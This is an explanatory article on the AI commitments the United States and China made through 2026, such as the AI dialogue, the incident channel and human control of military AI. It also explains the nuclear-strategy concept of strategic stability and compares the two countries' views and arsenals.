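# US–China commitments on AI and the meaning of strategic stability

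## What have the United States and China agreed about AI so far?

The United States and China have the world's two most advanced AI industries, and since 2023 their governments have talked on and off about how to keep AI from causing a disaster or a war between them. As of early December 2026, they have signed no treaty on the subject and issued no bilateral statement. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel, a direct line through which one government can tell the other about a serious AI accident or misuse. Each government announced this in its own document. In November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. China's published account of the meeting has a broader sentence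 about human control and does not mention the military.

These AI commitments fall under a broader agreement that the two leaders made in May 2026 to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". "Strategic stability" is a term from nuclear theory for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first or by building more weapons.

### What the different documents commit a government to

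A treaty is the strongest form of commitment. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines it as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, and requires the parties to carry it out in good faith. An American president needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the important ones. American law also lets the president conclude an executive agreement without that Senate vote. It binds the country internationally just as a treaty does, and the State Department has to report it to Congress, but a later president usually finds it easier to leave.

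A joint statement is a single text that both governments have agreed on and published. It is normally a political commitment, not a legally binding one. It still puts some pressure on each government to comply, because the other can quote its words back at it, so diplomats negotiate the wording closely.

A readout is one government's account of a meeting, which the other side has not approved. A White House fact sheet is a list of results, written largely to promote them. Neither has legal force. They are evidence of what the leaders agreed, and that evidence is good where the two governments' accounts match and weak where a point appears in only one.

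Remarks to the press rank below these. A spoken promise can bind a state: in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat. But that minister was answering another government on a matter within his own authority, which is very different from a Treasury secretary telling a television interviewer what two presidents said to each other.

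### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

The first agreement dates from 15 November 2023, when President Joe Biden and Xi met at an estate in Woodside, near San Francisco, and decided that their governments should hold talks on AI. In separate readouts, the Americans described the purpose as addressing the risks of advanced AI systems, while the Chinese listed an intergovernmental dialogue among the summit's results. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan (李豔), who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at a leading Chinese state think tank, treats the 2026 dialogue as a continuation of that decision.

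The United States and China have backed the same texts on AI, but only alongside other countries. Two weeks before the Woodside summit, both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. In 2024, each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution in the UN General Assembly.

The Woodside summit led to one meeting on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American team, and the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese one. They produced no joint text. In the Chinese account, which the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa relayed from Chinese state radio, the two sides had a constructive exchange on technological risks and global governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. The White House reported raising concerns about China's misuse of AI. No second round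 followed, and Xiao Qian (肖茜), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) that the world's two main AI powers then went two years without formal talks on AI.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their readouts in nearly the same words.

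### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, and had constructive exchanges on the subject, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The agreement became public on 19 May 2026, when Guo answered a journalist's question at his daily briefing. Earlier official accounts of Trump's state visit to Beijing that month do not mention AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef, poultry, rare earths, Iran and North Korea. The Chinese foreign ministry published *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) on the main talks of 14 May, and *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026) on the private meeting the next day.

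Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, is much better documented. Most of the work was done beforehand. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng the weekend before, and the two agreed on a formal AI dialogue, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập kênh liên lạc*, from the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP. Late on 25 September the White House released a fact sheet. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI, which says the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to set up the incident channel. The Chinese government published its own list of eight points, which Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) reproduces in full. The seventh point covers AI and matches the American text in substance, including the November date.

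This is the firmest AI agreement the two governments have reached, but it consists of matching announcements that commit each government only to talking and opening a line. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the line. The day after the visit, Trump limited what Washington might share, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that, with a lead of at least a year, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

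The third summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The state news agency Xinhua published China's readout that afternoon, in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026). AI appears among Xi's own remarks, where he says the two countries *should* communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. The agreement by "both sides", reported at the end, is a plan of action for the relationship as a whole. A reader of the Chinese text would therefore take human control of AI as something Xi urged on Trump. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), an analysis published two days later, reports that the foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for the plan.

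The American account exists only in spoken remarks. On the day of the meeting, the White House had published no readout of its own, according to RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026), a Polish radio report. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimal limits on AI would be a good thing, but when the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (Zhang Hanyu (張涵語), 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). The next day, Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), and Trump spoke at the White House of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that no written statement after the talks included the military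 understanding.

Beijing did not take an early chance to endorse the American version. The Chinese embassy in Washington issued a statement on the day Trump told Fox News that the two countries would work together on reasonable AI rules. udn's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範* quotes the statement, which repeated Xi's sentence on human control almost word for word and added nothing about rules or armed forces. The Chinese government has so far left itself free to interpret the understanding as it likes. That does not show that Bessent invented anything, since leaders often agree in private on things that one side prefers not to publish.

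### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The Dialogue has little formal structure so far. In their September announcements, the two governments gave it a subject, the "risks and benefits" of AI, and a date for the next round, but named no head, no members and no schedule beyond November. Bessent speaks for the American side, and his counterpart has been He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations with Washington. The first exchange also seems to have taken place inside trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published on 21 September, described the two teams as discussing AI during consultations on the economy and trade. The earlier talks in Geneva were held by diplomats and security officials. Using trade officials gives the Dialogue a route to both leaders, but probably also exposes it to disputes over tariffs and chips.

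Bessent has said the most about the agenda. In September he suggested that the talks might cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the purpose was to guard against shared risks and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, and he told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

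Comparing methods for testing models is a mild form of opening up, which Trump had ruled out six weeks earlier. Bessent may have meant comparing only general methods, without access to anyone's models. Until the officials meet and publish something, it is hard to know whose statement describes the policy.

China wants something slightly different from the Dialogue. Guo Jiakun called it an important path towards AI that benefits everyone, but put it second to the United Nations, which China wants as the main channel for governing AI. On 28 September, a reporter suggested to him that the new mechanism looked more like the American approach, limited to safety and warnings, than the broad programme China usually promotes. In etnet's report of the briefing, *《中美關係》中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*, Guo did not dispute this, but restated China's position on the UN and expressed willingness to keep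 talking.

The number of sessions is uncertain. In September, both governments referred to the "next" exchange, which implies that they had counted the pre-summit talks, or Geneva, as an earlier one. But Yeni Şafak called the November round the inaugural talks, and The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the Trump–Xi meeting. Bessent had promised that Shenzhen would advance the Dialogue. The only publicly recorded AI discussion in Shenzhen was between the two presidents, and the Chinese readout does not mention a session between officials.

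### The name "SI"

Since 2026 the Trump administration has called AI "super intelligence", or SI, because in Trump's view "artificial" makes it sound fake. The label can cause confusion, since researchers use "superintelligence" for a still hypothetical system that far exceeds humans at nearly every kind of thinking. The administration means AI in general, so an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary system.

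The White House listed the name among the September results, as a term both leaders had agreed to use. The Chinese documents do not support this. The eight-point list uses *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, throughout. Xi uses the same term in the Shenzhen readout, where *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), "super intelligence", appears once, in the summary of what Trump said. A Chinese reader would understand *chaoji zhineng* to mean a hypothetical kind of AI. When asked about the name in September, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", a courtesy that Mint's *US-China AI hotline* distinguishes from confirmation. The two governments therefore have different names for the same dialogue. This matters little for now, but they would need to settle on a name in any text that both had to sign.

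### The wording side by side

In the table, the American wording comes from the two fact sheets and from remarks by Bessent and Trump. The Chinese wording is the English version published by state media, from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) for September and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) for November.

| Occasion and subject | United States | China |
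|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May: AI talks | Nothing in the fact sheet | Nothing in the readouts; four days later a spokesman reported an agreement to hold a dialogue |
| Washington, September: dialogue | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Washington, September: incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
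| Washington, September: name | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Shenzhen, November: human control | Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Bessent, spoken) | The two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Xi, in the readout) |
| Shenzhen, November: next step | "joint guardrails" (Trump, spoken) | An action plan for the whole relationship |

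The summit of the G20, the group of large economies, is the next chance to turn any of this into a shared text. Trump will host it at his golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump, speaking in Florida, said Xi would come. The two will probably hold their fourth one-on-one meeting since May there, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says Putin unlikely to attend Florida G20*.

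## What does strategic stability mean in nuclear theory?

The phrase "strategic stability", which Trump and Xi applied to the whole US–China relationship in May 2026, comes from a narrow problem in nuclear strategy. American analysts developed the idea in the 1950s, when they realised that two countries that both wanted peace could still end up in a nuclear war because each feared the other would strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling did the most to shape it. The historian Benjamin Wilson, quoted in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, thinks it was perhaps Schelling's most important nuclear idea.

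### From vulnerable bombers to a theory of stability

In the early 1950s the United States could deliver atomic bombs only by aircraft, and the Air Force planned to fly its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases within Soviet range. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers there. *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) collects ten essays on the concept, and in his essay Gerson traces it back to this worry about surprise attack.

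President Dwight Eisenhower wanted American bombers in the air at the first clear sign of a Soviet attack. He said he could still recall them in flight, but a force that stayed on the ground "might never get off". Few people asked at first what would happen if Soviet generals reasoned the same way. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that meteors and electronic disturbances produced false images on Soviet radars too. If both air forces took off in response to such images, he said, they would meet over the Arctic and each would conclude that the other was attacking.

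Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that an attacker has to fear only the weapons that would still work after its attack. The paper, which reached a wide audience when *Foreign Affairs* published a version in January 1959, contradicted most commentators at the time, who believed that neither side would dare to start a war once both had nuclear weapons. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten old bombers would deter a Soviet force of ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate bases in very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million. A retaliating force also had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered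 or evacuated.

Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Wohlstetter considered what would happen if neither side had it. Each could then destroy the other's forces and society, but only by firing first. He compared this to a gun duel in a Western, where hesitating is the most dangerous choice. If both sides can retaliate whatever happens, a leader who sees an ambiguous radar signal can wait rather than fire immediately.

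Wohlstetter gave the two-sided case one paragraph, but others were already trying to measure it. In October 1958 American officials were preparing for a conference with the Soviet Union on surprise attack. *Stability* (1958), a classified paper from that work, used a mathematical model of missile attacks and retaliation to assess which inspection schemes would make a surprise attack less worthwhile. The conference, held in Geneva that winter, failed. The Americans wanted a technical discussion of inspection, while the Soviet delegation wanted to discuss troop cuts and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany.

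Schelling made the two-sided case his main subject, and devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) to what he called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". The chapter opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both may want only for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder believes *he* is about to shoot, so each has a reason to fire that neither had a moment earlier. Two nuclear powers can be in the same position. A small fear on one side gives it a small reason to strike, and the other side notices this and becomes more afraid. How far the fear grows depends on how much a side would gain by striking first, and it doesn't grow if there is nothing to gain.

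This led Schelling to an uncomfortable distinction between "good" weapons, which can hurt people but cannot damage the other side's nuclear forces, and "bad" weapons, which can destroy those forces before they launch and so tempt their owner to strike early. By this reasoning, an inaccurate missile on a hidden submarine, fit only for hitting cities, makes war less likely, while a missile accurate enough to hit a silo makes it more likely. Stability therefore requires both populations to remain exposed and both arsenals to be safe, a condition strategists call mutual vulnerability.

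In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin turned the argument into a policy. Until then, most people had taken arms control to mean disarmament. Schelling and Halperin began from the enormous advantage that modern weapons might give to whoever started a war, and argued that agreements should reduce it, whether or not the number of weapons fell. The policy could require a country to welcome improvements in its enemy's defences. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume, Schelling recalls that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviet Union was making its missiles harder to destroy. When some senators asked why, McNamara replied that Moscow would think of attacking only if it feared an American attack.

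### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Theorists usually divide strategic stability into crisis stability, in which no state has an incentive to strike first during a crisis, and arms-race stability, in which no state has an incentive to build more or different weapons in peacetime. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst who contributed to the volume by Colby and Gerson, argues that these are the same problem on different timescales. A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build more over several years.

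Acton gives historical examples of everything he describes except the firing of nuclear weapons. In October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, China's defence minister, Lin Biao, put Chinese nuclear forces on alert because he believed a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. In August 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, and the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and then dispersed the aircraft. In early 1962, Nikita Khrushchev learned that American officials had studied a first strike during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. This seems to be partly why he sent missiles to Cuba, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

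These steps usually make a force safer from attack. But a mobile missile that has left its garrison is harder to control, and the other side may take its departure as preparation for war.

### Why missiles with several warheads are dangerous

The type of weapon can matter more than the number. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and a single warhead aimed at a silo has an 80 percent chance of destroying it. If warheads succeed or fail independently, two warheads destroy the silo with 96 percent probability, because the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

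Suppose two sides each have 100 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it targets. If every missile carries ten warheads that can each hit a different target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs), one side can put two warheads on every enemy silo by firing only 20 missiles. The victim then has about 4 missiles left and the attacker has 80. If every missile carries a single warhead, an attacker who wants to put two warheads on each silo can cover only 50 silos, even by firing everything. About 2 of those 50 missiles survive, along with the 50 that were not attacked. Aiming one warhead at each silo works better for the attacker, but it still leaves the victim with about 20 missiles and the attacker with none.

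| Missiles on both sides | Attack | Victim has left | Attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten warheads each | 20 missiles, two warheads per silo | about 4 missiles (40 warheads) | 80 missiles (800 warheads) |
| One warhead each | 100 missiles, two per silo on 50 silos | about 52 missiles | none |
| One warhead each | 100 missiles, one per silo | about 20 missiles | none |

If each side has 100 missiles with ten warheads apiece, a leader who expects war can strike first and be left with 80 missiles against 4, or wait and be left with 4 against 80. If each missile carries only one warhead, the side that waits ends up better armed than the attacker. Counting missiles would not reveal this difference, because each side starts with 100 in every case.

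A missile carrying *m* warheads, each with a probability *p* of destroying a silo, can destroy up to *m* × *p* enemy missiles on average. If *m* × *p* is below one, the attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys. At *p* = 0.8, that is true of a missile with one warhead (0.8) but not of a missile with two (1.6). A ten-warhead missile is also the best target for the other side, since two warheads can eliminate ten. Its owner therefore has a reason to fire early, both because it can destroy several enemy missiles and because it could be destroyed first.

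The worry was real in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union had 308 of its largest missile, the SS-18, with up to ten warheads each, and the United States had roughly a thousand missile silos. On paper, the SS-18s alone could put two warheads on every American silo and have about a thousand to spare. Several things made such an attack much less attractive. Both countries had missiles on submarines, which an attack on silos would not destroy, and bombers that could take off on warning. A country could also launch its missiles before the incoming warheads landed, but it would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was genuine. And nobody had tested hundreds of warheads arriving together, and the first explosions could have destroyed the warheads behind them.

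### Kent and Thaler's index

Analysts at RAND tried to combine all these forces in one calculation. In 1989 Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and David Thaler published *First-Strike Stability*, which defined the condition as one where neither superpower perceives the other as pressured by the structure of the two forces to strike first in a crisis. Under this definition, a leader has to consider both what the enemy would gain by attacking and what the enemy thinks the leader would gain by attacking.

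Their method starts with an exchange like the one above, but with whole arsenals. One side attacks the other's weapons, and the victim retaliates with whatever survives. The analyst estimates the damage to each society and turns it into a cost. For each side, the cost is the damage it suffers plus a smaller penalty for the damage it fails to do to the enemy. The analyst then compares the cost of striking first with the cost of waiting and being struck. If *F* is the first cost and *W* the second, the ratio *F*/*W* is close to 1 when striking first brings hardly any advantage and close to 0 when it brings a large one. The index multiplies the two ratios:

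index = (*F*/*W* for the United States) × (*F*/*W* for the Soviet Union)

Suppose that either country would lose 60 points by striking first and 90 by waiting to be struck. Each country's ratio is 0.67, and the index is about 0.44. If both sides put more of their missiles on submarines, the loss from striking first might rise to 85, which would raise the index to about 0.89.

The ratio *F*/*W* is also the probability of enemy attack above which striking first gives a leader lower expected losses than waiting. A leader who strikes now suffers *F* for certain, while one who waits suffers *W* if the enemy attacks and nothing if the crisis passes. If *F* is 60 and *W* is 90, the leader would have to be more than 67 percent sure that an attack was coming before striking first reduced expected losses. If *F* is 20 and *W* is still 90, a 23 percent suspicion would be enough. A higher ratio therefore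 makes the balance more stable, because a leader can be more afraid of an attack without having reason to strike first.

The index is best for comparing one pair of arsenals with another. No value marks the point at which war starts, and multiplying the two ratios hides how the incentive to strike is divided between the sides. Two moderate ratios of 0.63 give the same result as one side with no incentive and another with a strong one. Each ratio also hides the size of the costs, since 0.9 could mean 90 points against 100 or 9 against 10, and those are very different wars. A deeper limitation, which Davis (1989) found in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, is that a leader might order a first strike out of desperation or fatalism, without comparing costs at all.

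The calculations still produced results that simply counting weapons would have missed. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), which used an earlier version of the method, found no undue instability between the arsenals of the time. It also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, since the kinds of weapons and how each country based them mattered more. A sequel, *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990), concluded that a nationwide missile defence, built by either superpower in competition with the other's missiles, would generally make the balance less stable. As the missile example suggests, a defence that can stop 40 warheads is useless against an attack by a thousand but could stop everything the victim had left after a first strike, so its owner would gain most from it by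 attacking first.

### The definition of June 1990

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote strategic stability into an official text on 1 June 1990, at a Washington summit between George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev. According to *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a chapter on how different countries interpret the term, this was the first time both sides had agreed on a use of it. In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (1990), published by the George Bush Presidential Library, they promised to seek agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and settle an appropriate relationship between offensive and defensive weapons.

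They also said they would do this by putting fewer warheads on each missile or bomber, giving priority to systems that could survive an attack, and seeking measures on "heavy missiles and MIRVed ICBMs", meaning large Soviet missiles such as the SS-18 and land-based intercontinental missiles with several warheads. These steps follow directly from the missile example. The statement was a political commitment, but its wording was precise enough for negotiators to test a draft treaty against it.

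START, the treaty the two countries signed in July 1991, halved the permitted number of warheads on heavy missiles. START II, which Bush signed with Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, in January 1993, banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles. Submarine missiles could still carry them, because an attacker could not find a submarine at sea and so could not use a few warheads to destroy many.

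The rule affected Russia more than the United States, because Russia kept far more of its warheads on large land-based missiles and would have had to rebuild much of its force. Its parliament approved START II only in 2000 and tied it to the survival of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences. Both governments had called that treaty "a cornerstone of strategic stability" (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1999). In the *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Principles of Strategic Stability* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2000), Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed that the capability for deterrence remained "a key aspect of stability". The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never entered into force.

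In 2010 the Obama administration decided to leave one warhead on each US land-based missile, to reduce the incentive for either side to strike first. Russia kept missiles with multiple warheads, which the New START treaty of the same year allowed.

### Narrow and broad definitions

The 1990 agreement did not settle what strategic stability meant elsewhere. Edward Warner, a Pentagon official who had worked on New START, distinguished three uses of the term, which Acton takes as his starting point in the volume by Colby and Gerson. The narrowest means that no one has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. A broader use means the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers. The broadest means a regional or global order in which states live together peacefully.

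Acton argues for an even narrower definition than the first, in which a relationship is stable when neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its nuclear forces because the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. This leaves out some kinds of nuclear use that most people would call unstable. For example, a weak country that is losing a conventional war might fire one nuclear weapon to frighten a stronger enemy into stopping. Acton accepts that governments should try to prevent this, but the remedies are different. Hardened silos and better early warning help a country that fears a first strike, but not one that fears an invasion, which might need stronger conventional forces or a promise that its enemy does not seek to overthrow its government. Some measures could reduce one danger while increasing the other, and using a single word for both would hide that trade-off.

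C. Dale Walton and Colin Gray take nearly the opposite view in the same volume. They consider a focus on the Russian and American nuclear arsenals "archaic", and doubt that mutual vulnerability could prevent a naval clash between China and the United States over Taiwan. They see stability as a matter of degree that depends on alliances, economics, technology and ideology as well as weapons. They also expect little from arms control, noting that the 1920s were its golden age and that the Great Depression soon made that decade's agreements irrelevant.

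Walton and Gray's account is closer to how wars begin, but it gives a government almost no way to decide whether a particular missile or treaty improves stability, and they concede that no one can reliably measure where the world stands on their scale. Acton's definition helps with such judgments, but only with those. Politicians have used both meanings, often without saying which. Acton compares the Russian government's use of "strategic stability" to diplomatic filler, and notes that Chinese scholars have questioned whether the concept fits their country's relationship with the United States at all. Americans have not agreed on a meaning either. Keith Payne and Michaela Dodge, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, advised Washington to agree on a contemporary meaning at home before starting stability talks with Moscow (NIPP 2021).

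### Does the concept mislead?

Pavel Podvig, a physicist who studies Russia's nuclear forces, called strategic stability a myth in a 2012 essay. He argued that the concept directs attention to calculations about missile exchanges that no real leader would act on, and gives governments a respectable reason to keep their weapons. Wohlstetter himself had come to a partly similar view by 1988, when he and Stephen Prowse rejected the idea that countries attack mainly because they wrongly believe the other side is about to attack. Wars have political causes, and a leader who expected even a handful of nuclear warheads to hit his cities would need a very strong reason to start one.

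The political scientist Robert Jervis answered that arms controllers had never claimed otherwise. Unstable forces can make a political crisis more dangerous, but they do not create it. Acton makes the same reply in Colby and Gerson's volume. History supports a limited version of the theory. No country has ever fired a nuclear weapon because it feared a first strike, but that fear has changed what countries do with their weapons, sometimes in very dangerous ways, as in Cuba.

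Some of the predictions that American analysts drew from the theory fared worse. Many analysts expected the Soviet Union to stop building missiles once it had a secure second-strike capability, but it continued through the 1970s. David Yost, who made this criticism in 2011, also pointed to evidence that Soviet leaders had never accepted mutual vulnerability and planned to fight and win a nuclear war. Interviews with former Soviet officials suggested that the arms industry had used its political influence to deliver more weapons than the armed forces had asked for. Acton concludes that feeling vulnerable can lead a state to build up its arms, but that it may not stop once it feels secure. He argues that Soviet war plans made stability more important, because a government prepared to strike pre-emptively might do so if it believed an attack was coming.

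American theorists assumed with very little evidence that Soviet leaders would react to vulnerability as they themselves did, which Gerson calls a logical leap. They turned out to be fairly accurate about pre-emption, since Soviet war planning in the 1960s relied entirely on striking before an American attack could land. Their expectations about the arms race were much less accurate.

Podvig's point about excuses for weapons also has some support. Gerson writes that the US Navy developed much of the argument for crisis stability in the late 1950s, while it was competing with the Air Force for money. Admiral Arleigh Burke wrote that forces safe from surprise attack would "gain time to think in periods of tension". He was right, but the argument also helped the Navy, which was building such a force with its Polaris submarines.

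### Can a nuclear balance be too stable?

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what later scholars called the stability–instability paradox. If both sides are certain that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a smaller one, so on this view a more stable nuclear balance gives less protection against conventional attack. This worried American strategists during the Cold War because NATO relied on nuclear threats to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and a perfectly stable balance would have made those threats hard to believe. India and Pakistan are the usual modern example. In 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the dividing line in Kashmir and the two countries fought a war at Kargil.

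The paradox depends on leaders being certain that a small war will stay small, and they seldom can be. Wohlstetter wrote in 1958 that any limited war between major powers was "explosive" and that the danger of general war grew with every skirmish. At Kargil, India kept its troops and aircraft from crossing the dividing line, so the nuclear danger seems to have limited the war without preventing it. Jervis accepted that, in principle, too much stability could "make the world safe for coercion and violence", but doubted that arms control would ever be that successful.

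Wohlstetter's remedy was to build stronger conventional forces, since he thought nuclear retaliation was no answer to a limited provocation. This resolves the paradox, but it requires a country that wants a stable nuclear balance to find another way to deter any provocation below the nuclear level.

### Limiting damage or accepting vulnerability

The most fundamental objection is moral as much as strategic. A stable balance requires each government to leave its own people exposed to destruction, which many officials found intolerable from the start. In 1955, a committee of scientists under James Killian, advising Eisenhower, foresaw a time when both sides could destroy each other whoever struck first. Later theorists would call this stability, but the committee called it a period of "instability" that was "fraught with danger" and urged the United States to postpone it as long as possible.

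The alternative is damage limitation, which means having enough accurate missiles, missile defences and shelters to destroy most of the enemy's weapons and survive the rest. Wohlstetter, who did much to establish the case for second-strike capability, did not dismiss it. He wrote that deterrence could fail by accident, and that defences might then make the difference between fifty million and a hundred and twenty million survivors. Builder (1978), in *The Case for First-Strike Counterforce Capabilities*, went further and argued that the United States needed a believable option to strike Soviet nuclear forces first, because the balance of conventional forces and of vital interests favoured the Soviets. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press revived the argument in 2009 and applied it to smaller opponents. They reasoned that a leader facing defeat and the loss of his regime might use a nuclear weapon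 to make Washington back down, and that the best way to deter him was to be able to destroy nearly all his weapons.

The main reply to the Cold War version was about cost. In the 1960s Kent spent most of a year studying every kind of programme for limiting damage to the United States. He recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that the Soviet Union could overwhelm whatever the Americans bought by spending less money to enlarge its attack. That finding helped to move American policy towards a secure second strike, but it depends on the opponent having the money and industry to keep adding warheads. Accurate weapons and defences might keep ahead for years against a country that has only a few dozen missiles or expands slowly.

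When the strategy is aimed at such a country, the objection concerns how that country would respond. A government that believes its enemy can disarm it has strong reason to put its missiles on higher alert, give local commanders permission to fire, or build many more missiles. Lieber and Press acknowledged that their strategy could push an adversary towards a "hair-trigger" posture, and thought the added deterrence was worth the risk. Acton's narrow definition does not settle whether they were right, but it clarifies the trade-off between a lower chance that a losing country uses a nuclear weapon to coerce its enemy and a higher chance that a frightened country fires first.

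## Do Washington and Beijing mean the same thing by nuclear stability?

Washington and Beijing only partly agree on what nuclear stability means. Both accept the core idea that neither side should be able to gain by firing first, but they disagree about how to ensure this. American officials learned arms control by negotiating with Moscow, and they look for known numbers of weapons, agreed limits and ways to check them. China has protected a much smaller force largely by hiding it. Before anything else, its officials want the United States to promise never to start a nuclear war, limit its missile defences and admit that it cannot escape Chinese retaliation.

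### Three unequal arsenals

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), estimates that the three largest nuclear powers had these warheads in January 2026:

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warheads, including retired ones | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 |
| Usable warheads | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads deployed with missiles and aircraft | 1,770 | 1,796 | 34 |

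The United States has about eight times as many nuclear warheads as China in total, and about fifty times as many deployed. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia has in its usable stockpile today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Chinese diplomats usually start from this comparison.

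American officials are more worried by how fast China's arsenal is growing and by its missile launchers. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. But China still seems to store most of its warheads apart from its missiles, and Kristensen and Korda do not think the missiles in the new fields carry several warheads each. Single-warhead missiles are poor weapons for a first strike because each can destroy at most one enemy silo. Kristensen and Korda think the few warheads China may now keep on missiles, together with an early-warning system it is developing, are meant to strengthen its second-strike capability.

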